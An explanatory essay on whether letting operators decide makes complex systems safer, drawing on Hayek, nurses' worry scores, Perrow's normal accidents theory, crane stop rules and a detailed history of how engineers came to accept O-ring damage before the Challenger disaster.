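# Decentralised decision-making as a safeguard: local knowledge, the Challenger disaster and AI development teams

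## Why might local decisions make a complex system safer?

Decentralised decision-making means letting the people who do or directly watch the work make decisions, within limits that apply to the whole organisation. Under central control, they report upwards and wait for an answer. Most organisations that do dangerous work mix the two. An airline, for example, lets the captain decide whether to break off a landing, while head office chooses the engines. Since the 1980s, sociologists, psychologists and engineers who study accidents have argued over the right mixture for nuclear plants, hospitals and spacecraft. Some writers now apply the argument to companies that build artificial intelligence (AI).

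The most common example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers who knew the booster rockets had argued against launching, though the same group of engineers had accepted damage to the rockets' seals for years.

An operator here is anyone who works directly on the system, such as a pilot, a booster engineer or a model tester. Local knowledge is what people learn from being close to a particular task, place or machine, and much of it is hard to put into a report.

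### The argument and where it comes from

Set out in steps, the argument for local decisions runs as follows.

1. Conditions vary from place to place and from moment to moment.
2. Operators notice these variations first.
3. Much of what operators notice they cannot report fully, or cannot report in time.
4. Rules cannot cover every case.
5. So operators who may respond to what they notice will stop some accidents that a distant centre would miss.

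The conclusion is modest because it doesn't address how many new accidents the same freedom might cause. An organisation deciding how to arrange itself needs to weigh those accidents against the ones prevented. The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that operators who notice something will usually respond well.

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument about local knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He granted that a group of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but contrasted this with "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as knowledge of a machine that is not fully employed, a surplus stock that someone can draw on when supplies fail, or a half-empty steamer that a shipper knows how to fill. A central planner cannot get this knowledge from statistics, he argued, because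 statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter a great deal to the decision. He concluded that the planner must find some way to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

Hayek was arguing against central economic planning, not writing about accidents. But he said the problem was not peculiar to economics, and some of his reasoning applies to safety. A valve that sticks on cold mornings, for example, is a particular circumstance of time and place. The rest applies badly, because Hayek thought that the man on the spot also needed news of the wider system, which prices supply in a market. When tin runs short, its users see the price rise and use less, without knowing why. A chemical plant has no equivalent measure of danger that rises at every workstation when a pump fails at the far end of the site. Markets can also tolerate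 more mistakes. Hayek was content if tens of thousands of buyers moved in roughly the right direction, whereas in a plant one wrong move may be enough to cause an accident. Anyone who applies his argument to safety has to explain how people will get the kind of information that prices provide in a market.

### How well the premises hold up on a hospital ward

Nurses spend far longer with patients than doctors do, so hospitals offer some of the better measurements of whether operators notice problems first. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses in four units of one hospital to score their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift, and again whenever it changed. Over 31,159 patient-shifts, the nurses flagged 492 possible deteriorations, and reviewers who did not know the scores confirmed 380 of these (77%). On an ordinary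 day a patient had a 0.15% chance of needing a transfer to intensive care; with a worry score of 4, the chance was 5.8%. Nurses in their first year were right less often than the others (68% against 79%), which suggests that local knowledge comes from experience as well as from being near the patient. However, the hospital hired its nurses selectively, and the reviewers examined only cases that nurses had flagged, so the 77% does not show how many deteriorations the nurses missed.

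When nurses' worry score rose to 4, they called a more senior clinician 98% of the time, and the clinician came to the bedside in 43% of cases. Some of those calls were only to inform, so the gap does not measure neglect. But Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) observe in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* that nurses often recognise deterioration through intuition rather than routine measurements. A nurse may therefore struggle to justify the alarm while the patient's vital signs are still normal. Nurses also write their concerns into the electronic record, but colleagues rarely look at them there, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*.

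These are different failures. If a nurse cannot put a worry into words, that is a reason to let the nurse act on it, but if the nurse has written it down and nobody reads it, the hospital might do better to fix its reporting process.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested a repair of this kind. Nurses who are worried about a patient check on them more often and record more. The researchers' software detected this pattern in the records and showed all the patient's nurses and doctors a green, yellow or red mark. The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use the software or not, and compared 60,893 hospital stays. Patients whose teams saw the marks had a 35.6% lower risk of dying in hospital. They were also about 25% more likely to be moved to intensive care unexpectedly, perhaps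 because doctors stepped in sooner.

The hospitals' rules for responding to a deteriorating patient stayed the same in both groups. The benefit therefore came from getting local knowledge to people who could already act, not from giving nurses more authority. This is a real problem for the claim that local knowledge cannot be passed on, since the software picked up from the nurses' behaviour some of what they could not easily say. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model using both vital signs and charting patterns predicted deaths and cardiac arrests better than a model using either alone, so the nurses' behaviour contains information that the vital signs lack. Still, the software had something to detect only because nurses were free to check on a patient more often when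 something bothered them. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti likewise says that the system would not work without the nurses' own decisions and expert opinions.

Even if planners write instructions for every contingency they can imagine, an operator under stress must still match a confusing situation to an abstract plan. The National Academies' workshop report *Distributed Decision Making* warns that such planning can give managers an illusion of predictability while denying operators the freedom they need. It also suggests that most organisations depend heavily on their operators' knowledge of the system's quirks, and that any change to the system, even an improvement, puts some of that knowledge at risk.

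Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) observe in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that operators have prevented some accidents by ignoring procedures and helped to cause others by following them. They add that operators who depart from procedure are praised or punished depending on the outcome.

### Complexity, coupling and Perrow's dilemma

The argument so far doesn't depend on the system being complex. The sociologist Charles Perrow introduced complexity into the discussion after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where more than half of the reactor core melted. His 1984 book *Normal Accidents* sorts technologies by two properties.

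The first is interactive complexity, Perrow's term for the way parts of a system can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can readily see. His everyday example, which also appears in Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, is a bad morning before an important appointment. A cracked coffee pot makes you late, so you rush out and lock your keys inside. The neighbour's car is dead, the buses are on strike, and the strike has left no taxis available. Each failure is trivial and each had a backup, but few people would realise beforehand that buses and taxis are not separate backups.

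In a tightly coupled system, the parts depend on each other so closely that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. *Be Like Pixar, Not NASA*, an article in the American magazine *Reason*, gives the example of a floor covered with standing dominoes, where once one falls it is very hard to stop the rest.

A system can have either property without the other. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia entry on his theory, describes a dam as tightly coupled but easy to understand, since everyone can see what has broken even if nobody can stop the water. A university is loosely coupled, since a substitute can take an absent teacher's class and a dean can withdraw a mistaken decision, but its parts affect one another in many unexpected ways.

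The dilemma arises in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity calls for local discretion because small failures can combine in ways that no designer foresaw, so nobody can have written the response in advance. The operators nearest the equipment have the best chance of working out what is happening, but they need room to probe, try something and change their minds. Tight coupling calls for central control because trouble spreads while the operators probe. The processes are fast and run in a fixed order, a fix in one unit may upset the next, and Perrow holds that only people at the top have a complete view of the system's state. A nuclear plant needs both local discretion and central control, but the two conflict. Operators cannot explore an unexpected failure if they have to wait for orders, but if they act on their own judgement they may set off something elsewhere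 that they cannot see. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for a system to be centralised and decentralised at the same time.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Assembly line: neither pressure is strong | Dam: central control |
| **Complex interactions** | University: local discretion | Nuclear plant: both, in conflict |

Three Mile Island shows how hard the local half of the task can be. Four failures coincided there. Three had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any of the four on its own. The instrument readings were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training and cut back the emergency flow of water, which made things worse. About two hours in, someone who had just arrived saw what the others had missed, and by Perrow's account this saved the rest of the core. The operators were as close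 to the reactor as anyone could be, but they knew its state only through the instruments, so they had little advantage over a distant expert with the same readings.

Perrow found that risky systems were fairly consistently too centralised, which he attributed to the preferences of designers and managers. But he also saw advantages in immediate, centralised responses to failure, so his work only partly supports pushing authority downwards. He saw no clear solution short of massive redesign. In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (1999), he proposed breaking risky systems into units with monitored links between them, and accepting the loss of efficiency. Air traffic control already works somewhat like this. Dulac and colleagues describe how its designers divided the airspace into sectors and kept ample distance between aircraft, so that controllers can correct a mistake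 before it endangers anyone. Researchers who study organisations that rarely fail have disputed whether central and local control exclude each other as firmly as Perrow believed.

Decentralising a system is different from loosening it, though the two are easily confused. Loosening reduces coupling, so trouble in one part spreads less readily to others, whereas decentralising changes who may act. The *Reason* article, which applies Perrow's ideas to AI, conflates the two when it recommends loosening the system by moving decisions to the lowest possible level. If a company hands decisions to its operators but leaves the parts of its system as dependent on one another as before, a failure in one part can still spread to the rest.

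Perrow's well-known theory also covers fewer disasters than people might expect. He wrote in *Normal Accidents*, in The Montreal Review, that in a normal accident everyone tries very hard to play safe, but failures still interact and cascade. He did not count Challenger as a normal accident because he thought people had made large, avoidable mistakes.

### Authority to stop, to adapt and to go

"Letting operators decide" can mean giving them at least three kinds of authority: to stop an action, to adapt how people carry it out, and to start or release it. An organisation can grant one of these and withhold the others, as the American rules for construction cranes deliberately do.

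*1926.1419 Signals—general requirements*, a crane rule from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), requires anyone on the site who becomes aware of a safety problem to signal a stop to the crane's operator or the person giving signals. OSHA's *§ 1926.1417 Operation* (2012) requires the operator to obey a stop signal "irrespective of who gives it". The operator may also refuse a load over any safety concern.

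Fewer people may adapt the work, and only within limits. A "competent person" must adjust the equipment or the work to allow for wind, ice and snow, which no rule-writer in Washington could do. Nobody on the site may lift more than the crane's rated capacity, even if they are sure the crane would hold.

Starting is the most restricted of the three. Only one person at a time may direct the crane, although anyone can give the stop signal. When the operator stops to raise a safety problem with that person, work resumes only after both agree that it is solved. When the operator has refused a load, a qualified person must determine that the lift is safe before it goes ahead. OSHA's *Summary and Explanation of the Rule, Subpart CC* (2010) quotes a definition of "qualified" that refers to things like a recognised degree, certificate or professional standing.

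A needless stop usually wastes some time, while a wrong start can kill someone, so it makes sense to let many people stop the work and few people start it. Dulac and colleagues note a similar restriction on aircraft carriers, where low-ranking crew may abort a landing but may not make the opposite decision. This arrangement works only if stopping is safe. A crane that halts in mid-lift still has a load hanging from it, so the rules forbid the operator to leave the controls except under strict conditions. At Three Mile Island, the operators did harm through a kind of stop when they cut back a flow of water that the core needed.

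### What would count as evidence

If managers overrule operators' warnings and a disaster follows, that alone is weak evidence that the operators should have made the decision. Perrow complains that when investigators find conditions A and B at the scene of an accident, they blame A and B, and nobody investigates the plants that had both and suffered no accident. Similarly, to judge how much weight a warning deserves, an investigator would need to know how often operators gave similar warnings when nothing was wrong.

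Hindsight can distort judgements about safety. Perrow describes a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia that OSHA inspected and declared very safe. After an accident there shortly afterwards, the inspectors returned, called it "an accident waiting to happen" and fined the company. By contrast, a decision to stop that prevents an accident is easy to overlook, because it leaves no wreckage and often no record.

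Better evidence comes from recording operators' judgements before anyone knows the outcome, as with the nurses' worry scores, or from comparing similar workplaces that give operators different amounts of authority. The argument would be stronger if operators' interventions proved right often enough to justify the false alarms, or if workplaces with more local authority had fewer serious accidents after researchers accounted for the kind of work. A case where central decision-makers had the operators' information in time and still chose badly would also support it, because better reporting would not have prevented the mistake.

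Accidents in which several locally sensible decisions combined to cause harm would count against the argument, as would trials in which better reporting saved as many lives as local authority could have. Cases in which operators saw the danger first but gradually came to accept it would be a more serious problem. They would confirm that the people closest to the work notice danger first, but also show that letting those people decide would not have prevented the harm.

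## How did engineers come to accept damage to Challenger's seals?

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lifting off from Florida, killing all seven people on board, including Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident traced it to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where the seals had failed to hold back hot gas.

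The engineers responsible for the seals had known for more than four years before the disaster that hot gas sometimes damaged them in flight. They examined the boosters after each launch, saw the damage before anyone else did, and repeatedly recommended flying again. They had the most local knowledge of the joint, yet they seem to have responded badly for years, whereas the argument for local decisions assumes that people who notice a danger will usually respond well to it.

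Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who wrote *The Challenger Launch Decision*, spent about nine years investigating how engineers came to accept the damage, according to *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996). She called the process the normalisation of deviance, in which a group reinterprets a sign of danger as acceptable and then uses that judgement as the standard for its next decision. "Deviance" referred first to the hardware, which was not behaving as its designers had predicted.

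### How the joint worked

Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Where two cases met, a tongue on one rim fitted into a slot on the other. Two rubber O-rings, each about 0.28 inches (7 mm) thick, ran around the joint to seal it. Workers packed putty between the cases to protect the rings from heat.

The rings needed the motor's own pressure to seal properly. At ignition, the pressure was supposed to push the putty towards the primary ring, compress the air between them, and force the ring into the gap it had to close. If the primary ring failed, the gas would reach the secondary ring and push that one into place instead. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rubber.

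Thiokol had based the design on the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever made. But the Titan's cases had closely fitting insulation, and its single ring, unlike Thiokol's two, was not meant to take the main force of the pressure. To fit the second ring, which seemed to make the joint safer, Thiokol had to lengthen the tongue, and the longer tongue bent more easily under pressure.

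### The record of damage, 1977 to 1985

Engineers first saw a problem with the joint in 1977, before any shuttle had flown. They pumped water into a test case until it reached about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The case survived, but the joint opened slightly, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. The opening loosened the rings in the first milliseconds after ignition, just when they had to seal.

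Thiokol's engineers doubted that the opening would cause serious trouble. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, were much more worried. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote in October 1977 that leaving the joint unchanged was "unacceptable". He also drafted two memos, which his branch chief sent to his superiors in January 1978 and January 1979. In the second, Ray warned that the secondary ring could lose all contact with the surface it had to seal against. The Presidential Commission found no reply to either memo. NASA settled for larger rings and thicker shims (thin strips of metal that tighten the joint), and in September 1980 a review committee judged the motor's certification satisfactory.

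In its flight-by-flight record, the Commission distinguishes two kinds of joint. Field joints connected the large sections of case that crews assembled at the launch site, and nozzle joints connected the case to the exhaust nozzle. "Blow-by" means gas got past a ring before the ring had sealed.

| Launch | Flight | What engineers found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | STS-2 | Erosion 0.053 inch deep in the primary ring of a field joint |
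| April 1983 | STS-6 | Signs of heat on the primary rings of both nozzle joints |
| February 1984 | 41-B | Erosion in one field joint and one nozzle joint |
| April 1984 | 41-C | Erosion in a nozzle joint, signs of heat in a field joint |
| August 1984 | 41-D | Erosion in one field joint and one nozzle joint, with blow-by in the latter |
| January 1985 | 51-C | Blow-by in two field joints and both nozzle joints; first heat damage to a secondary ring |
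| April 1985 | 51-D | Erosion in both nozzle joints |
| April 1985 | 51-B | A nozzle joint's primary ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inch; the secondary ring lost 0.032 inch |
| June 1985 | 51-G | Erosion and blow-by in both nozzle joints |
| July 1985 | 51-F | Signs of heat in a nozzle joint |
| August 1985 | 51-I | Erosion in a nozzle joint |
| October 1985 | 51-J | No damage |
| October 1985 | 61-A | Blow-by in two field joints, erosion in a nozzle joint |
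| November 1985 | 61-B | Erosion in both nozzle joints |

The other flights of those years came back with undamaged rings, except for STS-4, whose boosters sank and could not be inspected. Damage was rare until early 1984 and common afterwards.

Much of the increase came from a safety check. After assembling a joint, workers pumped air between the two rings to check that they sealed. The putty could hide a faulty ring by holding back the air, so NASA and Thiokol raised the pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. But the stronger blast blew holes in the putty, and at launch each hole could focus a jet of hot gas on one spot of the primary ring. Engineers had found one damaged field joint in the first nine flights, when the test pressures were lower, but at 200 pounds over half of all missions had one. The share of flights with nozzle-joint damage rose from 12% to 56% and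 then to 88% as the pressure went up. Engineers at both organisations knew of this side effect and accepted it because they thought it more important to be certain that the ring could seal.

There was also confusion about whether the secondary ring counted as a backup. In December 1982, after further tests, Marshall officially stopped treating it as a reliable one and listed the joint among the parts whose single failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, so in March 1983 headquarters approved a waiver exempting the joint. But several of the responsible managers still believed that the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases, and some paperwork at Thiokol and Marshall showed the old classification long afterwards.

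### From warning to acceptable risk

Looking back on her research, Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes a sequence of five steps that recurred from launch to launch.

1. A sign of possible danger appears, such as a burnt ring.
2. Officials acknowledge the danger on record.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. Officials accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies.

Flight 41-B, launched on 3 February 1984, is an example of how engineers came to accept the damage. When workers took the boosters apart, they found a charred patch about an inch long on the primary ring of a field joint. A nozzle ring had also eroded. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall gave the problem a number in its tracking system.

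In the review, Thiokol argued that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inch. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inch of simulated erosion had still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch, roughly three times the pressure in the motor. The review also brought out doubts. Keith Coates at Marshall complained that Thiokol had not shown how well a damaged ring would seal, and that Ray disputed the company's figures for how far the joint moved. George Morefield, chief engineer at another booster contractor, thought the joint was more likely to fail than the Titan's and proposed a panel to reconsider the putty.

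On 8 March the erosion was recorded in Marshall's tracking system as "not a constraint to future launches", and on 30 March NASA headquarters approved the next flight while accepting that some erosion might occur. That flight, 41-C, launched on 6 April and returned safely with an eroded nozzle ring, so the process of assessing and accepting damage could begin again. NASA ordered a formal review of the joints that April, but Thiokol did not give its final answer until August 1985, after eight more shuttle flights.

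The numbers in this argument were less reassuring than they looked. The 0.095 inch figure was only about 5% above 0.090 inch, the worst erosion that engineers thought possible. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, later told the Commission that the margin was a factor of about two and a half, but he was comparing the deepest erosion seen so far in any field joint (0.053 inch) with a later test in which a ring sealed with 0.125 inch missing. Both calculations also assumed that the ring would seal before the gas attacked it. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialised in the seals, described blow-by as "a race" between the gas eroding the ring and the ring closing the gap. The 0.090 inch limit did not cover cases where the ring failed to close the gap in time.

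Once headquarters had accepted erosion on these grounds, later reviews could refer back to that decision. After the much worse damage on 51-C in January 1985, the chart for the top-level review listed the risk as acceptable because exposure to the gas was limited and there was a backup ring, although Marshall had officially stopped relying on that backup more than two years earlier. The chart cited the 41-C review as its authority.

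The damage to 51-B should have been harder to accept, since the erosion of 0.171 inch was almost twice the supposed maximum. Engineers concluded that the ring had never been able to seal and that the putty had hidden this during a leak check at only 100 pounds. They raised the pressure for later flights and kept the erosion model. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal status for problems serious enough to hold up a flight, and then waived it for every flight up to and including Challenger. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, asked him why a failed prediction for the nozzle joint had not led him to doubt the same analysis of the field joint. He answered that engineers had found a specific cause for the nozzle failure, and that crews were already checking the field joints at the higher pressure.

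Mulloy said that before each flight he checked whether the latest damage fell within "our experience base". Each time a shuttle returned safely with a damaged ring, that damage became part of the experience base, so the test became easier to pass. The original standard had been that gas should never reach the rings, but by 1985 nobody was measuring the damage against it. One manager told Vaughan that "you can't go back" after accepting the first anomaly.

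Engineers working on a new machine have to revise some standards after experience, because some of their first predictions will be too pessimistic. But a run of successes is weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. If every launch had carried a 1-in-25 chance of catastrophe, there would still have been about a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, which is what the shuttle programme had achieved before Challenger. The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette. Vaughan replies that nobody was simply trusting to luck, since engineers tested and calculated at every stage. That seems right as a description of what they did. But she also says that a successful mission turned each new limit into a precedent, and Feynman's criticism is fair to that extent.

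### Why the warnings looked weaker at the time

Readers of the table above know that the disaster followed, but the engineers received the same information one flight at a time, mixed with news about thousands of other parts. *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) divides the warnings into three groups.

Engineers received mixed signals, which are warnings followed by signs that all is well. They would find a damaged ring, trace the damage to a cause such as a piece of lint, correct that, and then see no damage on several flights. After the erosion on 41-D in August 1984, for example, the next two flights had none. Engineers could reasonably think the problem was under control, though some flights would also have had no damage if the problem occurred at random.

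A weak signal is hard to interpret, or seems to come from circumstances that are unlikely to recur. Vaughan's example is 51-C, which launched in January 1985 after three nights at about 20°F (−7°C) on the pad. It was the coldest launch until then, with its rings at 53°F (12°C), and it had the worst blow-by. Thiokol told Marshall in February that low temperature had made blow-by more likely. But its engineers thought the cold spell was the worst in Florida's history and did not expect another. In Boisjoly's words, there was "no scramble to get temperature data".

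That signal was weak partly because of how NASA and Thiokol had handled it. In early 1985, Thiokol ran bench tests to see how quickly a squeezed ring sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring kept contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. Thiokol sent these results to Marshall in August. According to the Commission, nobody considered them alongside the flight history until it did so after the accident. Before the accident, field joints had suffered heat damage on three of the twenty flights with rings at 66°F or above, and on all four of those with rings at 63°F or below. Three of those four flights were on record by the end of January 1985, and the fourth flew in January 1986.

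Routine signals become less alarming with repetition. Vaughan argues that frequent erosion reassured the engineers. She writes that it occurred on every flight from mid-1985, a slight overstatement because 51-J had no damage. The engineers had chosen the higher leak-check pressure knowing that it would cause more erosion, so they expected to see more of it, and seeing it suggested that they understood the joint. This explains well why they accepted shallow damage, but it explains less well why they stayed calm after 51-B, when the erosion far exceeded the prediction. They needed a separate explanation for that flight and found one within days.

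Being close to the work gave the engineers more warnings than anyone else received, but it also gave them more reassurance, because they saw every successful fix and every clean flight. An outsider who looked at the joint once, in the summer of 1985, might have been more alarmed than they were. People who argue for local decisions tend to overlook this reassurance.

### Three pressures on the engineers

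Engineers who were becoming worried still signed recommendations to fly, and the pattern of information does not explain why. Vaughan attributes their decisions to three pressures in NASA's culture that people there saw as a normal part of doing the job properly.

The first was technical rigour. NASA had inherited from the Apollo programme a rule that launch recommendations had to be based on quantitative analysis. Engineers could follow a hunch in the laboratory, but it counted for little in a formal review. The rule was meant to keep out wishful thinking, and it probably did. For the joint, however, the figures of 0.090 and 0.095 inch supported flying, while much of the worry was hard to quantify. Nurses face a similar difficulty when they sense that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs change.

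Vaughan calls the second pressure political accountability. After Apollo, Congress no longer gave NASA whatever it asked for, and the agency won approval for the shuttle by promising that it would largely pay for itself by carrying satellites into orbit on a regular schedule. After only four flights, NASA declared the shuttle "operational", meaning the test period was over. This made it hard to interrupt the schedule to find out why a part was behaving oddly, as long as the existing data indicated that it was safe. It also affected which problems seemed urgent. A booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the parachutes, because a booster whose parachutes failed would sink and be expensive to replace, whereas "on the joints, we were just eroding O-rings".

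The third, bureaucratic accountability, meant rules and paperwork. Preparing a shuttle involved a huge number of procedures, and as the launch rate rose, staff worked evenings and weekends to complete the forms, which left less time to think about the hardware. People who had followed every procedure also felt that they had done all they could for safety.

On this account, production pressure could affect engineers' decisions without a manager ordering anyone to cut corners, because the engineers already took the schedule as given. This is a problem for any plan to protect safety by moving decisions from managers to engineers, since the engineers would bring the same pressures with them.

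### How the organisation kept the danger out of sight

NASA had several groups assigned to catch this kind of error, as well as flight readiness reviews that ran from the contractor through Marshall to headquarters. Vaughan attributes both failures to structural secrecy, her term for how division of labour and hierarchy keep information from people who need it, without anyone hiding it.

Engineers at the bottom of the review process could argue all day over thick packs of charts, but the top-level review might get two pages and ten minutes. Thiokol's analysis of flight 51-C, presented on 12 February 1985, filled 18 pages and named low temperature as a concern. When the top-level review met nine days later, only one chart remained, and it did not mention temperature. Whoever shortened the material may only have been trying to help busy people. Safety inspectors from outside the project were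 no better placed to judge the risk, because they visited infrequently and relied on the engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

Other gaps were closer to clerical errors. Marshall did not tell the management levels above it about the July 1985 launch constraint. In December, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the erosion problem in the tracking system, although the redesign was unfinished. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to". Mulloy and a colleague testified that they rejected the request, but that the staff who ran the system marked the problem as closed by mistake. That entry is dated 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. As a result, nobody raised the constraint at Challenger's readiness review.

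According to the Presidential Commission, the officials who finally approved the launch did not know the recent history of the joint, and would very probably have decided otherwise if they had known all the facts. This supports Vaughan, but an earlier briefing is evidence against putting too much weight on structural secrecy. On 19 August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters a detailed account of the earlier cases of erosion and said the lack of a good secondary seal was "most critical". The Commission judged that this should have been enough to stop flights until the joint was fixed. Headquarters let flights continue, but the same briefing had concluded that it was safe to fly, so headquarters received the warning together with the engineers' reasons for not acting on it. Better reporting would have passed on the local group's mistaken belief that the joint was safe to fly,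 along with its data.

### Mistake or misconduct?

The Commission found that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risk "apparently because they 'got away with it last time'". According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, it also found that managers at both had known or should have known that the joints were hazardous. This wording was somewhat more careful than the explanation most people took from the investigation, because "should have known" describes negligence. Most people concluded that managers had knowingly gambled, ignoring their engineers and breaking safety rules to keep to the schedule.

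Vaughan at first thought the disaster was a case of misconduct. She had written about corporate crime and wanted an example from an organisation that did not make profits. About a year into the work, she closely studied the three most controversial alleged rule violations and found that all three actions complied with NASA's rules. The Commission had been angry that Mulloy "waived" the launch constraint, as if he had ignored it, but at NASA a waiver was a formal document that followed an extra review. Its members had also been shocked to find "acceptable risk" on charts for the boosters. Vaughan found the phrase on charts for other parts of the shuttle too, because a 1981 NASA procedure required engineers to state whether the risks remaining before each flight were acceptable.

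Her most important discovery was that the engineers who argued against launching Challenger the night before had themselves produced the analyses that justified the earlier flights. Even in 1985, while some of them were writing alarmed memos, they continued in the official reviews to recommend flying. She concluded that the disaster was a mistake that came from conformity, as people did what their profession and their employer expected of them.

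The evidence for joint responsibility is strong, but it is weaker for her further claim that managers kept every rule on launch decisions. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the Commission found that Marshall had not done so. Under Marshall's own 1980 definition, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had either solved the problem or had good reason to think it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy applied a looser test when he asked about past experience. Neither departure proves that anyone knowingly risked the crew's lives, but "conformity" slightly overstates how closely managers followed the rules.

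Vaughan may also play down the early warnings too much. She points out that Ray called "no change" unacceptable, rather than the design itself, and later helped make some of the changes. But the Commission's chapter on the joint quotes that phrase correctly, and the 1979 memo Ray drafted called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable". She also argues that when Boisjoly wrote of a "catastrophe" in July 1985, colleagues would have read the word as a standard category, which NASA applied to more than 700 other parts. But Boisjoly went on to write of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which is hard to see as routine language.

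When Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation. He told her, "You make us sound like puppets." She described him as angry because her explanation seemed to leave him no capacity to act. He had reason to think that particular people had made choices. In October 1985 he had complained in writing that Thiokol's management was not supporting the team set up to fix the seals. That month his colleague Robert Ebeling opened a report with the word "HELP!" and wrote that the team was "constantly being delayed by every possible means".

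These complaints went to Thiokol's managers, including Allan McDonald, who directed the company's booster project. McDonald's role shows how hard it is to sort the participants into two camps. In December 1985 he signed the letter asking NASA to close the erosion problem, enclosing the redesign plan and noting that a full solution would take some time.

One reply to Boisjoly is that explaining why a choice seemed sensible does not show that it was unavoidable. Vaughan's own evidence includes an earlier launch that the booster engineers delayed by two months, so they could stop a flight when they were convinced they should. It therefore seems possible to accept most of her history and still hold managers responsible for under-resourcing the repair effort in 1985. Her account is better at explaining why the group felt safe in 1984 than at excusing those who ignored the group's growing unease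 a year later.

Giving the decision to the engineers would probably have changed very little in 1984, because they agreed with the managers. By late 1985 it might have changed a good deal. Ebeling told other members of the seal team that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. When the Commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

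### Hindsight, and a term that has spread

Another objection to Vaughan's theory is that normalisation of deviance may be easy to recognise only after an accident. Before each launch NASA accepted known risks in many parts of the shuttle, and most of those decisions never hurt anyone. If Challenger had flown safely and Thiokol had then replaced the joint, the same decisions might have looked like patient engineering. Vaughan chose her case because it ended in disaster, though she recognises this problem in other people's work. She notes that 15 working engineers took part in the discussion on the eve of the launch, and that the Commission called as witnesses only the seven who had opposed launching.

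Vaughan guarded against hindsight mainly by reconstructing the decisions in order from papers written at the time, and interviewing the key managers only afterwards. This reduces hindsight in her account, though not in her choice of case. A better answer to the hindsight objection is that Ray recognised the danger in 1977, Morefield in 1984 and Boisjoly in 1985, all before the disaster. The case cannot show how often equally serious warnings about other parts were not followed by a failure.

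Many writers now use "normalization of deviance" more loosely, for any shortcut that has become a habit, such as a nurse or doctor switching off a monitor before the patient has fully woken up. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, a profile of Vaughan published forty years after the accident, explains the term as the way departures from safety protocols become ingrained. Such shortcuts are dangerous, and they resemble the O-ring story in one respect, because the practice seems safer each time nothing goes wrong. But the remedies differ. Stricter enforcement might stop people from taking shortcuts, whereas Thiokol's engineers were mostly following procedures that gave them a way to approve the damage.

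*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) is the largest attempt to draw this work together. The team used the looser meaning, defining the process by repeated departures from standard procedures that bring no bad consequences. In February 2021 they searched four databases, found 147 different papers, and kept 33 that applied the idea to safety in high-risk industries. Fourteen were about healthcare and nine about energy, chemicals and similar industries; the rest covered fields such as railways, aviation and firefighting. The team left out papers that dealt only with the space shuttle, to see how the idea had spread to other fields.

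One researcher then marked the passages about normalisation and, after discussion with the team, grouped them under seven headings. Four concern the organisation: production pressure, leadership, culture, and the design of procedures and workplaces. The other three are growing used to risk, the absence of bad consequences, and how people respond to early warnings. Sedlar and colleagues arranged the seven in a cycle. Organisational pressures encourage a departure from procedure, nothing bad happens, people come to see the risk as smaller, and the next departure becomes easier. The researchers also report that a new protective measure can lead people to take more risk, because they treat it as a solution instead of a last defence. NASA's confidence in the secondary ring closely fits this pattern.

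Eleven of the 14 healthcare papers discussed production pressure, but only three of them discussed people becoming used to risk, compared with eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries. Sedlar and colleagues suggest that the difference may reflect what medical staff are willing to discuss, since medicine tends to blame individuals for errors.

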